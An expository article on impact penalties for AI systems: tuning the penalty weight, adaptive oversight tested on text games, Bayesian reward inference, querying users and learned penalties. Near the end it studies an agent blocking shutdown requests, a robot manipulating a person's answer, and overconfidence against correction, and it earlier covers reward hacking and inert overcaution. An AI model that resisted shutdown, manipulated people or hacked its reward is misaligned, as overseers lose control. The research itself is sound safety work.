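In the delivery example, suppose that any movement by the robot eventually changes the weather, adding the same amount to the deviation of both routes. The shortcut still deviates by 4 more than the detour, so the lower limit stays at 0.5. But the detour now earns less reward per unit of deviation, so the upper limit falls.

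| Deviation from the weather | Detour | Shortcut | Usable range of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 to 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 14 | 16 | 20 | None |

Real weather would not affect both routes equally. If the difference favoured the shortcut by more than 4, the measure would rate the detour as more disruptive.

The problem is most serious when ordinary actions have chaotic effects. Lindner and colleagues contrast moving around, which a system needs to do for almost any task, with firing a weapon it carries. A penalty that discourages movement stops normal work, while discouraging the system from firing the weapon has little effect on that work.

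Better prediction makes the problem worse. A robot that can't forecast next month's weather expects the same chance of rain whether it moves or not, so it predicts no deviation. A robot with a powerful model of physics might work out exactly how its trip down the corridor will change the rain. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limitations help here, because whether or not it is switched on, it will give similar probabilities to events it can't predict. A penalty that works on a weak system could therefore leave a more capable one inert. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a system with better predictions needs a better impact measure. They don't recommend restricting the system's predictions, because it has to foresee side effects to avoid them.

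A less detailed description of the world can help. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a system that forecasts demand for an online shop can use broad totals instead of modelling every customer. But even a coarse description can include chaotic effects, such as changes in the weather. An advanced system might also change how it describes the world to improve its predictions, and the designer would then no longer control the level of detail.

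The remaining solution is a deviation measure that gives little weight to harmless change. People don't usually mind if a robot's movements alter the weather slightly, but they would mind if it caused a hurricane. A measure based on which goals the robot can still achieve may ignore much of the harmless change. For example, if one goal is to display flowers in a vase, breaking the vase makes this harder whether or not it rains next month. This approach requires choosing goals that most chaotic changes don't affect.

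### Lowering the weight until something happens

A designer might start with a very high weight, at which the system does nothing, and lower it until the system begins to work. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this the most obvious way to set their version of λ, but warn that it doesn't seem especially safe. The AI could do nothing for a million steps, and the next step could take the weight past the safe range to a dangerous level. Nobody knows the correct weight in advance, so the designer can't tell how small the steps have to be.

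Suppose the weather adds 6 to both deviations, so that the usable range is 0.5 to 1. The designer starts λ at 10.2 and lowers it by 1 each time. The robot waits at every weight down to 1.2. At the next weight, 0.2, it takes the shortcut and breaks the vase. Lindner and colleagues point out that any fixed step size, like other common tuning methods, carries this risk.

Dividing λ by a constant at each step is safer than subtracting. If the designer halves λ each time, the search can't skip a range of workable weights whose top is more than twice its bottom. But the designer doesn't know this ratio in advance, and a workable range may not exist. With the crude measure, the robot goes straight from waiting to breaking the vase as λ falls, however small the steps are.

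The designer can tune the weight in simulation, where breaking a vase does no real harm. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing the system in a series of increasingly realistic environments. They compare this to testing a financial trading system on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. Such tests can reveal ordinary damage, but the range of workable weights depends on the rewards and deviations in the environment, so a weight that is safe in simulation may be too low in the real world. They also suggest using the penalty as a signal to ask for help. When a high-reward action also has a high penalty, the system would consult the designer instead of making the trade-off on its own.

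Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry is that no safe weight may exist. If people notice that the AI has done anything at all, they may report and discuss it, which could affect AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. A harmless action would then have a large impact just because an AI took it. In the weather example, this publicity would add a large amount to the deviation of every action except doing nothing, leaving no usable range of weights.

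### Exempting the effects people want

The designer can keep the weight high and exempt the wanted effect from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein reason that people usually have a much clearer idea of the good effect they want than of the bad effects to avoid.

Their simplest version exempts the AI's message to its users. The penalty then compares the worlds with the AI on and off, given the same message in both. To make this possible, a separate device produces a random message if the AI is off. The AI can then send useful advice without a penalty for the advice itself, but is still penalised for influencing the world in any other way. The exemption does not make the message safe, and a message from a powerful AI could be very dangerous.

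A more restrictive version exempts one result from the penalty. Suppose people want stock market advice. They choose one of a thousand stocks, following the AI's recommendation if it is on and picking at random if it is off, and later announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. If they announce that it did, the AI has to have left the world much as it would have been after a lucky random pick. A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so the AI is making more likely an outcome that would be unlikely but not bizarre without it.

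Armstrong and Levinstein's third example involves an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would not help to aim a laser at it, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. They instead imagine two AIs, one that calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and one that calculates the vertical coordinate. Each AI's objective counts only the worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so giving the correct answer has little impact. Both AIs therefore give correct answers, and the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can move around and see each other, because each then sees that the other is on and has to treat that as false.

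These schemes show that a strong penalty doesn't have to prevent all useful work. But each requires people to specify precisely the effect they want, and they are thought experiments that Armstrong and Levinstein did not test. They also suit a system that answers a single question better than a robot that has to act all day in a busy house.

### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah argues that an impact measure probably can't combine three properties: objectivity (it is value-agnostic), safety (it prevents every catastrophic plan) and usefulness (the system can still do some worthwhile things). He thinks researchers have clearly aimed for objectivity and safety but have paid too little attention to usefulness.

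Shah illustrated this with a constant penalty of 1.01 for any action. In Turner's first version of attainable utility preservation, no plan could earn a reward above 1, so this penalty would make every action worse than doing nothing, and the system would never act. Yet by Shah's count, the penalty satisfies every criterion in Turner's 2018 list except that the measure should correspond to a natural concept. Shah thought it might satisfy even that one, since it is natural enough to say that any action has more impact than inaction.

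He also proposed that a useful measure should at least rule out human extinction while still allowing most of what people use AI for today. He doubted that an objective measure could meet even this standard. If people had cared enormously about being better than machines at games, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would have been a catastrophe. An objective measure ignores what people value, so it would have to treat AlphaGo the same way whether or not people cared about this.

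The delivery robot has the same problem if the detour crosses ground that another community considers sacred. An objective measure assigns the same deviations whoever lives in the building, so the robot takes the same route in either case. It has to wait to be safe for both communities.

This argument assumes that the measure must be safe for any values people might have had. A designer only needs it to be safe for the people who exist, and a measure might be safe for them without using any information about them. But the designer would need to know a good deal about their values to check that it was safe.

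Shah has said that he hasn't proven his claim and that his argument isn't strong enough to convince everyone. He uses the claim to challenge designers of new proposals to explain how they avoid the conflict. Krakovna took a similar view on AXRP (2021) and credited him with the point.

Turner replied that he had concentrated on preventing bad outcomes and did not expect it to be too hard to relax the penalty later. He accepted that usefulness might belong on his list, but objected to calling the problem unsolvable, because it is easy to mistake not seeing a solution for there being none. He had spent hardly any of his two months of work on the measure making it less restrictive. He also said nobody had yet found a goal his system couldn't pursue in a low-impact way, since the penalty only ruled out particular methods.

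Shah tentatively gave the example of designing a robot to care for elderly people. He expected that Turner's system either couldn't do this task or would allow some other plan that led to catastrophe. Turner thought human approval would help. People are more likely to switch off a system that does things they dislike, and being switched off changes what the system can achieve, so the penalty would reflect some of what people want. Shah replied that the more the system relies on approval, the less objective its impact measure is.

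Turner later said that Shah's three properties were about right as criteria, but he can accept them as criteria without agreeing that they conflict. The disagreement remains open. The constant penalty is only one example of a measure that is objective and safe but not useful, and showing that every objective and safe measure is useless would take a much more general argument.

### Adjusting the weight during use

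Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, changes λ while the system is running, so that the designer doesn't have to find the right value in advance. The designer chooses a target α, which is the average amount of harm to allow per action. After each action, the method observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight:

λ_next = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

The step size η controls how quickly the weight λ changes. If η and α are both 0.1, a harmless action lowers λ by 0.01, and an action with a loss of 1 raises it by 0.09. The weight therefore stays level if one action in ten is harmful. If harm is more frequent, the weight rises and the system becomes more cautious.

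The inertness threshold turns this rule into a guarantee. Once λ reaches λ̄, the system takes only the default action, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless, so the weight starts to fall. It can therefore never rise above λ̄ + η, provided it doesn't start higher. Since every loss pushes the weight up, this limits how many losses there can be. If λ₀ is the starting weight, the average loss over the first n actions is at most

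α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / n

The bound holds for any sequence of states, even one that an adversary chooses, but it is weak at first. With λ̄ = 4, λ₀ = 0 and both α and η at 0.1, the average loss could be as high as 0.51 over the first 100 actions, compared with about 0.14 over the first 1,000. Overman and Bayati construct a worst case in which the system does harm at every step until λ reaches λ̄, which would take 45 actions with these numbers. A higher starting weight would reduce this early harm, but the system might then do nothing useful for a long time.

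The guarantee depends on the default action being harmless in every state, which letting go of a car's steering wheel is not.

Someone also has to observe the loss after each action. Overman and Bayati show that the method tolerates delays and some random errors in these observations. If the losses arrive up to D steps late, the bound rises by D/n, which shrinks over time. The effect of random errors that average out to zero also shrinks. But consistent errors, such as always underestimating harm, can leave the average loss permanently above the target.

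The method also allows harm at the target rate, so it can't protect against a catastrophe that only has to happen once. Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to extremely rare disasters and should be used alongside monitoring of individual actions.

Suppose α is 0.05 for the delivery robot and breaking the vase is a loss of 1. With the discriminating measure, a fixed weight of 1 would lead to no broken vases. But the adjustable weight falls after every harmless delivery. Eventually it drops below 0.5 and the robot breaks a vase, which pushes the weight back up. In the long run the robot breaks a vase on one delivery in twenty, which keeps the average loss at α.

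With the crude measure, the weight λ settles around 1.67. The robot waits nineteen times out of twenty, and the other time it takes the shortcut and breaks the vase. It never takes the detour, because this measure has no usable range of λ and adjusting λ automatically can't create one.

Setting α to zero would stop the weight from ever falling. With the discriminating measure and a step size of 0.1, a robot whose weight starts at zero would break five or six vases and take the detour from then on. But one very rewarding harmful action could raise the weight so far that the robot becomes permanently inert in every other situation too.

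### Results in games and a changing grid

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players often gain by lying, stealing or hurting other characters. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions by how well they served the player's goals. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, each checking a different concern, such as honesty or harm. The default was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations that another choice would have avoided. They ran two games, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*, ten times each for 100 steps, starting with λ at zero.

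| Setting | *Kendrickstone*: violations | *Kendrickstone*: reward | *Pendragon*: violations | *Pendragon*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations stayed fairly close to the targets but were slightly above the 5% target in both games. Overman and Bayati attribute this to 100 steps being too few for the early excess to disappear.

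How much reward the agent lost depended on the game. In *Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target earned about as much as the agent with no penalty, and the small difference is well within the variation between runs. In *Pendragon*, the agent with a 10% target kept 76% of the reward it could earn without a penalty. This figure overstates the result, because always choosing the default already earned 57%. The method recovered 44% of the reward lost by always choosing the default.

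The games are also an easy test to pass for a penalty that might leave a system inert, because their default action continues the story. Even an agent that always takes the default makes progress, whereas a delivery robot that always took a default of waiting would deliver nothing. Separate copies of Sonnet 4.5, the model that played the games, also judged which actions were violations, so the results don't show how well the method works when the model has trouble recognising harm.

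In an appendix, Overman and Bayati compare their method with attainable utility preservation (AUP) at a fixed penalty weight, λ. They built a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without entering squares where animals live. There are many animals in summer and few in winter, so the risk keeps changing. Both methods used the same penalty, based on Q-values for avoiding each of eight species, and differed only in how they set λ. Neither used the scale from the original AUP formula.

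With a fixed weight of 0.2, the agent did some harm on 22.5% of steps and earned a total reward of 62. With an adjustable weight and a target of 22.5%, it did harm on 22.9% of steps and earned 70. The share of steps with harm also varied much less between runs with the adjustable weight, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the fixed weight.

Two example journeys of 70 steps show how the agents behaved. Harm here is the total number of animals in the squares the agent entered.

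| Season | Weight | Harm | Longest wait | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed | 88 | 24 steps | 34 |
| Summer | Adjustable | 61 | 14 steps | 24 |
| Winter | Fixed | 19 | 33 steps | 19 |
| Winter | Adjustable | 55 | 12 steps | 36 |

In winter, the agent with the fixed weight stood still for 33 consecutive steps, although there were few animals to harm. The agent with the adjustable weight explored more and did almost three times as much harm, which Overman and Bayati consider the right trade-off. Across both journeys, the adjustable agent did slightly more harm, 116 compared with 107. Overman and Bayati designed the grid to bring out the advantage of an adjustable weight. The result is fair evidence that a fixed weight can suit one season and not another, but it doesn't show how often real tasks change in this way.

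## Treating the penalty as evidence that can be revised

Overman and Bayati's adjustable weight responds to harm after it happens, and it changes the penalty for every kind of action at once. What people say doesn't affect it. If the owner of the vase tells the delivery robot she is about to throw it away, the penalty for breaking it stays the same. A Bayesian system would treat the penalty as a belief about what people mind and revise that belief for this vase alone.

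### The penalty as a prior

Statisticians often add a penalty called a regulariser when they fit a model to data. In ridge regression, they minimise the model's errors plus λ times the squared size of its coefficients. This gives the same answer as starting with a bell-shaped prior over the coefficients, centred on zero, and updating it on the data. Lindner and colleagues mention the same reading of impact penalties, in which the penalty encodes prior knowledge and λ controls how far the system's conclusions should move from it. Similarly, when Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility preservation, they wrote that λ loosely expresses the designer's beliefs about how badly the specified reward might be wrong.

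The comparison with ridge regression is incomplete. In ridge regression, each new data point adds to the error term while the penalty stays the same size, so enough data outweighs the prior. With an impact penalty, the specified reward takes the place of the error term. That reward grows as the system does more work, but doing more work is not evidence that people welcome it.

A short derivation shows what belief a penalty corresponds to. Suppose the true reward equals the specified reward minus the cost of side effects. An action causes d units of deviation, and unit i has an unknown cost Cᵢ to people. Before seeing any evidence, the designer expects each unit to cost λ on average. Then

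R_true = R_spec − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_d)

E[R_true] = R_spec − λ × d

The second line is the general formula for an impact penalty. A system that maximises the penalised reward therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises expected true reward under this prior. The costs don't have to be independent, because expected values add either way.

The two systems differ once evidence arrives. The Bayesian system replaces λ with E[Cᵢ | evidence], which may rise for one object and fall for another. The fixed-penalty system keeps using λ for every object, as the Bayesian system would if it never updated.

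The derivation assumes that expected harm grows linearly with deviation, so that the tenth unit does as much expected harm as the first. This assumption fails if an owner needs only one of her two vases, since losing the last one matters more. The derivation also assumes that the system maximises expected value, so that a 1% chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 10. Finally, it requires that the specified reward is right about the task itself and that a unit of deviation carries the same expected harm for every kind of change.

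On this reading, λ is the average harm per unit of change, which the designer can estimate. If λ instead represents a limit on deviation, as in the Lagrange multiplier view, evidence about preferences affects it only when the designer changes the limit.

The prior also explains why a strong penalty leaves a system inert. With the discriminating measure, the delivery robot waits at any λ above 4. A designer who chooses such a weight is in effect claiming that each unit of deviation does more than 4 units of harm. If that were true, the robot would be right to wait, because a detour that earns 8 and causes 2 units of deviation would do more than 8 units of harm. The robot is inert because the designer's belief about harm is mistaken, and evidence could correct that belief.

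Suppose λ starts at 5, and the designer gives this estimate the weight of four observations. The robot then sees people walk the same route twice, causing the same small disturbances, and nobody minds. The estimate for that kind of change falls to (4 × 5 + 2 × 0)/6, or about 3.3, and the detour becomes worthwhile. But the robot has to get this evidence by watching or asking, because just waiting never shows it whether anyone would have objected to its moving.

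### Two pieces of evidence about one vase

Suppose that breaking the vase does 10 units of harm if the owner values it and none otherwise. The detour harms nothing, so it is worth its full reward of 8. The shortcut has a reward of 10, so its expected value is 10 minus 10 times the probability that she values the vase. The robot should take the shortcut only if that probability is below 0.2.

The robot starts with a probability of 0.5. It then notices that the vase is intact in a busy hallway. A valued vase would survive there with a probability of 0.95 and an unwanted one with a probability of 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

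(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.70

This is the kind of inference that Shah and colleagues automated. Next, the owner calls the vase rubbish. The robot's model gives this remark a probability of 0.02 if she values the vase and 0.9 if she doesn't, so the new posterior is

(0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.9) = 0.05

| Evidence so far | Probability that she values it | Expected value of the shortcut | Bayesian robot | Fixed penalty, λ = 1 |
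|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 5.0 | Detour | Detour |
| The vase is intact | 0.70 | 3.0 | Detour | Detour |
| She calls it rubbish | 0.05 | 9.5 | Shortcut | Detour |

With the fixed penalty and the discriminating measure, the detour scores 6 and the shortcut 4, whatever the owner says. The designer could make the robot take the shortcut by lowering λ below 0.5, but the robot would then break all the other vases on its round too.

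The fixed weight corresponds to a permanent belief. At λ = 1, the penalty for the shortcut is 4 higher than for the detour, which is the difference a Bayesian robot would apply if it were always 40% sure that the owner valued the vase. At any weight above 2.5, the difference is more than 10, the most that she could lose.

The Bayesian robot also takes the detour at first without a deviation measure, whereas no penalty weight makes a robot with the crude measure take it. However, somebody had to supply a cost, a prior and four likelihoods for a single vase, while an impact penalty needs only one measure and one weight for the whole building.

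### The written reward as an observation

The specified reward is also evidence about what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should treat it as an observation about the intended reward, and should interpret it in the context in which the designer wrote it. Their assumption is that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

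P(R_spec | R_true) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true reward the robot would earn on average if it followed R_spec in the training environment. The number β describes how reliably the designer writes a good reward. If β is zero, the written reward carries no information about the true one, and if β is large, she almost always writes a reward that produces the best behaviour in training. Combining this likelihood with a prior gives a posterior over possible true rewards.

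In their main example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She trains it on maps of grass and dirt and never thinks about lava. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava, because the reward includes no penalty for it. But a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in training, because those maps contained no lava. Her written reward is therefore equally likely whether or not she wants the robot to avoid lava, so the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior. The robot does learn about grass, because a different grass penalty would have changed its path in training.

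The exact posterior takes a lot of computation because it compares the written reward with every other reward that Alice could have written, and each comparison requires working out how a robot with that reward would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. The first samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The second has the robot infer a reward as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. β is larger when Alice is assumed to be a more reliable designer.

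In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simpler versions, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain. In the harder ones, each terrain produced a noisy reading of 50 numbers, and the robot had no feature for lava. Robots that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even without a lava feature. All the methods did worse when Alice defined her reward on the output of a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

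The same inference helped with reward hacking. In one version, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched in training, but a new kind of terrain registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The literal robot went to this terrain if it was closer than the real target, while the cautious one went to the real target, where both readings matched.

Inverse reward design makes a robot cautious about whatever its designer's tests left open, while an impact penalty makes it cautious about change. Suppose Alice's test room had contained a vase on the direct path, and she had kept a reward under which the robot broke it. A robot using inverse reward design would treat this as evidence that she doesn't much mind, but an impact penalty would still protect the vase. If the test room had contained no vase, the robot using inverse reward design would remain uncertain about the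 vase's value, and whether it avoided breaking one would depend on its prior and on how it plans under uncertainty.

### Other choices as evidence

People reveal preferences in many other ways. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these as a choice from a set of options, some of which the person may never have thought about explicitly. The designer of the learning system specifies the set and a function ψ, which translates each option into something the robot could do. The person is more likely to choose option c if the corresponding behaviour has a higher reward r:

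P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum is over every option c′ in the set, and β again measures how reliably the person chooses well. Because all kinds of evidence have the same form, a robot can combine them in a single posterior.

| What the person does | What they could have done | Behaviour that the choice represents |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | Pick the other | The chosen route |
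| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Push it differently | The original movement, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Let it continue | The movement so far, followed by standing still |
| Writes a reward | Write a different reward | What a robot with that reward would do |
| Leaves a room in a certain state | Leave it in another state | The past actions that could have led to it |

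Switching off a robot therefore gives it evidence it can use later. Suppose the owner has called the vase rubbish, and the robot sets off on the shortcut believing with probability 0.05 that she values the vase. She presses the off-switch. Let β be 0.3, and let standing still be worth 0. If she values the vase, letting the robot continue is worth 10 − 10 = 0, so she presses the switch with probability 0.5. If she doesn't, continuing is worth 10, and the probability is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. After the press, the robot's belief that she values the vase rises to 0.36. The next time it comes past, the shortcut's expected value is only 6.4, so it takes the detour.

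Jeon and colleagues warn that the inference may get worse if the system assumes the wrong set of options. For example, the owner might have switched the robot off because visitors had arrived, not because of the vase. As β becomes very large, each choice also becomes a strict constraint, and the system rules out any reward under which another option would have been better. A single slip by the owner could then eliminate the true reward, and no later evidence would restore it.

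### How uncertainty can make a robot inert

An appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* points out that maximising expected reward is equivalent to planning with the average of the possible rewards. This is why a single number λ was enough in the derivation above, but it also means the robot ignores how uncertain it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew a sample of rewards from the posterior and had the robot choose the route with the best worst case across the sample. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as taking actions whose reward varies little across the possible reward functions.

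Worst-case planning can waste evidence. After the owner's remark, the probability that she values the vase is only 0.05. If the robot samples 20 possible rewards, there is a 64% chance that at least one assigns value to the vase. If one does, the worst case for the shortcut is 0, and the robot takes the detour as if she had said nothing.

It can also stop the robot altogether. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the detour crosses a fragile floor and does damage worth 9. The expected value of the detour is 7.91, but its worst case is −1, so a robot that compares worst cases will wait. The robot is inert even without an impact penalty, because almost any action would be harmful under some reward that it can't rule out.

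One alternative is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is how much less the robot earns than it would have if it had known the true reward from the start.

| | Ordinary floor | Fragile floor | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Detour | 8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Waiting has the better worst case, but the detour has the smaller largest regret, because waiting would forgo a reward of 8 on an ordinary floor. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tested both rules in systems that were still asking questions about the reward. Policies that minimised the largest regret had much lower regret under the true reward. However, this rule can still make a system inert. If the fragile floor were worth 20, the largest regret from the detour would be 12, compared with 8 from waiting, and the robot would wait despite the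 1% probability that the floor is fragile.

Worst-case planning also has a baseline problem, because the worst case depends on what counts as zero. Adding a constant to a feature never changes a plan that maximises expected reward, but it can change a worst-case plan. If the robot's current state scores zero under every possible reward, the robot tends to stay put when the possible rewards differ widely. If the zero point is the average behaviour in training, the robot prefers familiar terrain. The second choice worked best in the lava maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between training and test maps, which usually left a familiar route to the target.

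They also recognise that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. A robot can't tell lava from gold just by noticing that neither appeared in training. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

### Asking before acting

A Bayesian robot can calculate the value of asking its owner a question. If it assigns a probability of 0.70 to the vase being wanted, it takes the detour and scores 8. A question that settled the matter would have a 30% chance of revealing that the vase is unwanted, and the robot could then take the shortcut and score 10. Asking therefore raises its expected score by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the robot should ask if the burden on the owner is less than that. A robot with a fixed penalty gains nothing by asking, since no answer can change its score.

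Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe a robot that divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure about. It treats the uncertain ones as forbidden until the user gives permission. In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and other routes involve moving a box that might hold something fragile, opening a closed door, or both.

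The robot first works out which features could ever matter, by finding the best route for each combination of permissions, and asks only about those. One of the boxes and one of the doors never lie on a best route, so it ignores them. That leaves four features and 16 combinations, of which the algorithm can skip 11. If the robot may ask only one question, about a limited number of features, it picks the one with the smallest regret against an imagined opponent, who chooses both what the user would allow and which other question would have been better. Zhang and colleagues report that this method found better questions than the best known heuristic, and took less time than a more exhaustive search.

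That method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, considers a robot that has none. The robot could keep every rule by staying in place, so the paper also requires it to reach the goal. It asks questions until it either finds a plan that the user's permissions allow or proves that none exists and reports this.

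The order of the questions affects how many are needed. In one example, both routes to the switch change feature 1. The upper route also changes feature 2, and the lower one changes feature 3. The probability that the user allows a change is 0.5 for feature 1 and 0.6 for each of the others. Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes at once. A natural alternative is to pick the route most likely to be acceptable and ask first about its most promising feature, but that means starting with feature 2 or 3, which takes 2.24. Finding the best order exactly is impractical for larger problems, but a faster method came close to it in tests.

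With these methods, a robot that stops because the user has forbidden the carpet and the door can explain why it stopped, and the user can reconsider. However, the methods depend on the user understanding the features, answering correctly and having time to reply. The robot also can't ask about a feature that is missing from its description of the environment.

### Learning a penalty from feedback

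Yes-or-no permissions don't show how bad a side effect is. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) had a system learn a separate penalty function from feedback. The system gathers examples of harmful and harmless actions, trains a model to predict the penalty in situations it hasn't seen, and then makes a new plan.

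They replaced the penalty weight with slack, the most task reward the system may give up to avoid side effects. In the delivery example, a slack of 2 is just enough for the detour, since 10 − 2 = 8. The robot couldn't wait unless the slack were at least 10, so this limit prevents inertness directly. It also puts the task ahead of avoiding side effects when the two conflict, so the researchers apply the method only to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

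When the harmful actions are known and avoidable, the system can calculate the slack it needs, which is the difference in reward between the best plan with all actions available and the best plan without the harmful ones. If no plan remains after the harmful actions are removed, the system cannot do the task without causing some harm.

They tested the method on two kinds of 15 × 15 grid. In one, an agent pushes a box and may dirty a rug, and in the other, a car may splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. Simulated people gave several forms of feedback.

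| Feedback | What the system learns | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | How bad each action is | People can rarely give exact numbers |
| Strict approval | Which actions have any side effect | Mild and severe effects look the same |
| Lenient approval | Which actions have severe effects | It misses mild effects |
| Corrections | An acceptable action whenever the system goes wrong | Someone has to watch constantly |
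| Demonstrations | Where the system's plan differs from a person's | It treats every difference as harmful, and learns nothing about places the person didn't visit |

With 500 samples, exact penalties and strict approval both significantly reduced side effects. Corrections needed relatively few samples. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more of them didn't always reduce the harm further. Strict approval did worse in some box-pushing tests where every route caused some damage, because the agent couldn't tell which route was least bad.

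Saisubramanian and colleagues also tried a weighted penalty modelled on relative reachability, using a penalty learned from random questions. It performed poorly however much feedback it received, but did much better with a perfect model of the side effects, sometimes about as well as a system that knew every penalty in advance. This suggests that the weighted version was more sensitive to errors in what it had learned. The result is weak evidence about relative reachability itself, because the researchers had to change the method substantially to fit their setting.

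If every route to the goal crosses a rug, feedback cannot prevent damage. The researchers suggest that a person could then rearrange the room, for instance by removing the rug. Their algorithm proposes changes that slow the task by no more than a set amount.

### The case for a fixed rule

A fixed penalty ignores misleading evidence as well as useful evidence. The delivery robot took the word "rubbish" as almost conclusive because its model assigned only a 0.02 probability to an owner saying this about a vase she values. If she has a dry sense of humour, the right figure might be 0.2. The posterior probability that she values the vase would then be 0.35 rather than 0.05, and the detour would still be the better choice. If she repeats the joke and the robot, still using 0.02, counts it as independent evidence, that probability falls to about 0.001.

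A fixed weight is also a guess, and no later evidence can correct it. A designer can reduce the risk from bad likelihoods by using a low β, which makes each choice count for less, or by having the robot confirm an answer before it does anything irreversible. These precautions work less well if the errors share a cause. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a simple pattern of independent mistakes. A designer who always forgets fragile objects would make the same mistake in every reward she writes, so more rewards would make the robot more confident but no more accurate.

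Bayesian updating also can't discover a preference that is missing from the hypotheses. If no reward in the prior depends on the bath water in Armstrong's bucket, then no evidence will lead the robot to protect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its red, green and blue values. Their method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of the features, and a weighted sum of colour values probably can't represent what Alice wants. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the type of floor from the features that the box-pushing agent could learn from, the agent became worse at avoiding damage to the rugs.

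The designer could add a catch-all hypothesis, which holds that an object matters for some reason the model doesn't include. But the model would have no likelihoods for it, so evidence couldn't raise or lower its probability. The hypothesis would add a constant expected loss to every change, just as an impact penalty does. A designer who thinks the model may be missing hypotheses therefore has a Bayesian reason to keep part of the penalty fixed. The fixed part still can't protect anything that the deviation measure doesn't register.

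A robot that gets more reward when people call things rubbish may also have a reason to persuade them to do so. Bayes' rule offers some protection, because a robot can't expect an honest question to move its belief in the direction it prefers. Suppose the robot's belief is 0.70 before the owner speaks. There is a 28% chance that she will call the vase rubbish, which would lower the belief to 0.05, and a 72% chance that she won't, which would raise it to 0.96. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 0.70.

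This protection fails if the robot can influence the answer in ways that its model ignores. For example, it might put the vase next to the bins before asking her. A correct model would discount her reply, but one that treats the reply as a free choice would not. A fixed penalty gives the robot no incentive to influence what people say, although the robot might still try to game the deviation measure.

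Another objection is that a system may become too sure of itself for a correction to change its behaviour. When the robot's belief was 0.05, one press of the off-switch raised it to 0.36. Had the belief been 0.001, the same press would have raised it only to about 0.01, and the robot would still have preferred the shortcut. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) describes a related result, known as the off-switch game, in which an AI system accepts being switched off if it is trying to maximise a person's utility and is uncertain what that is. Hudson notes that the system must already have this aim, that giving it this aim is a difficult open problem, and that the result may not hold if the person or the system has only partial information.

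Hudson proposes a way to make a system accept correction however confident it is. In his example, an agent heads for a target and crosses a square where it may receive a request to shut down. It could detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Penalising the agent for refusing a request would lead it to press the button, and rewarding it for accepting one would lead it to seek out requests.

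His method first lets the agent refuse requests without losing reward, so that pressing the button isn't worth a detour. It then scores each action by the total reward the agent would expect if it refused all requests, and gives the agent this score immediately, whether or not the agent refuses. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent now does best by going straight to the target and shutting down if asked. The method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking requests when doing so loses it no reward, so people must ensure that disrupting their channel for sending requests would lose the agent at least a little reward.

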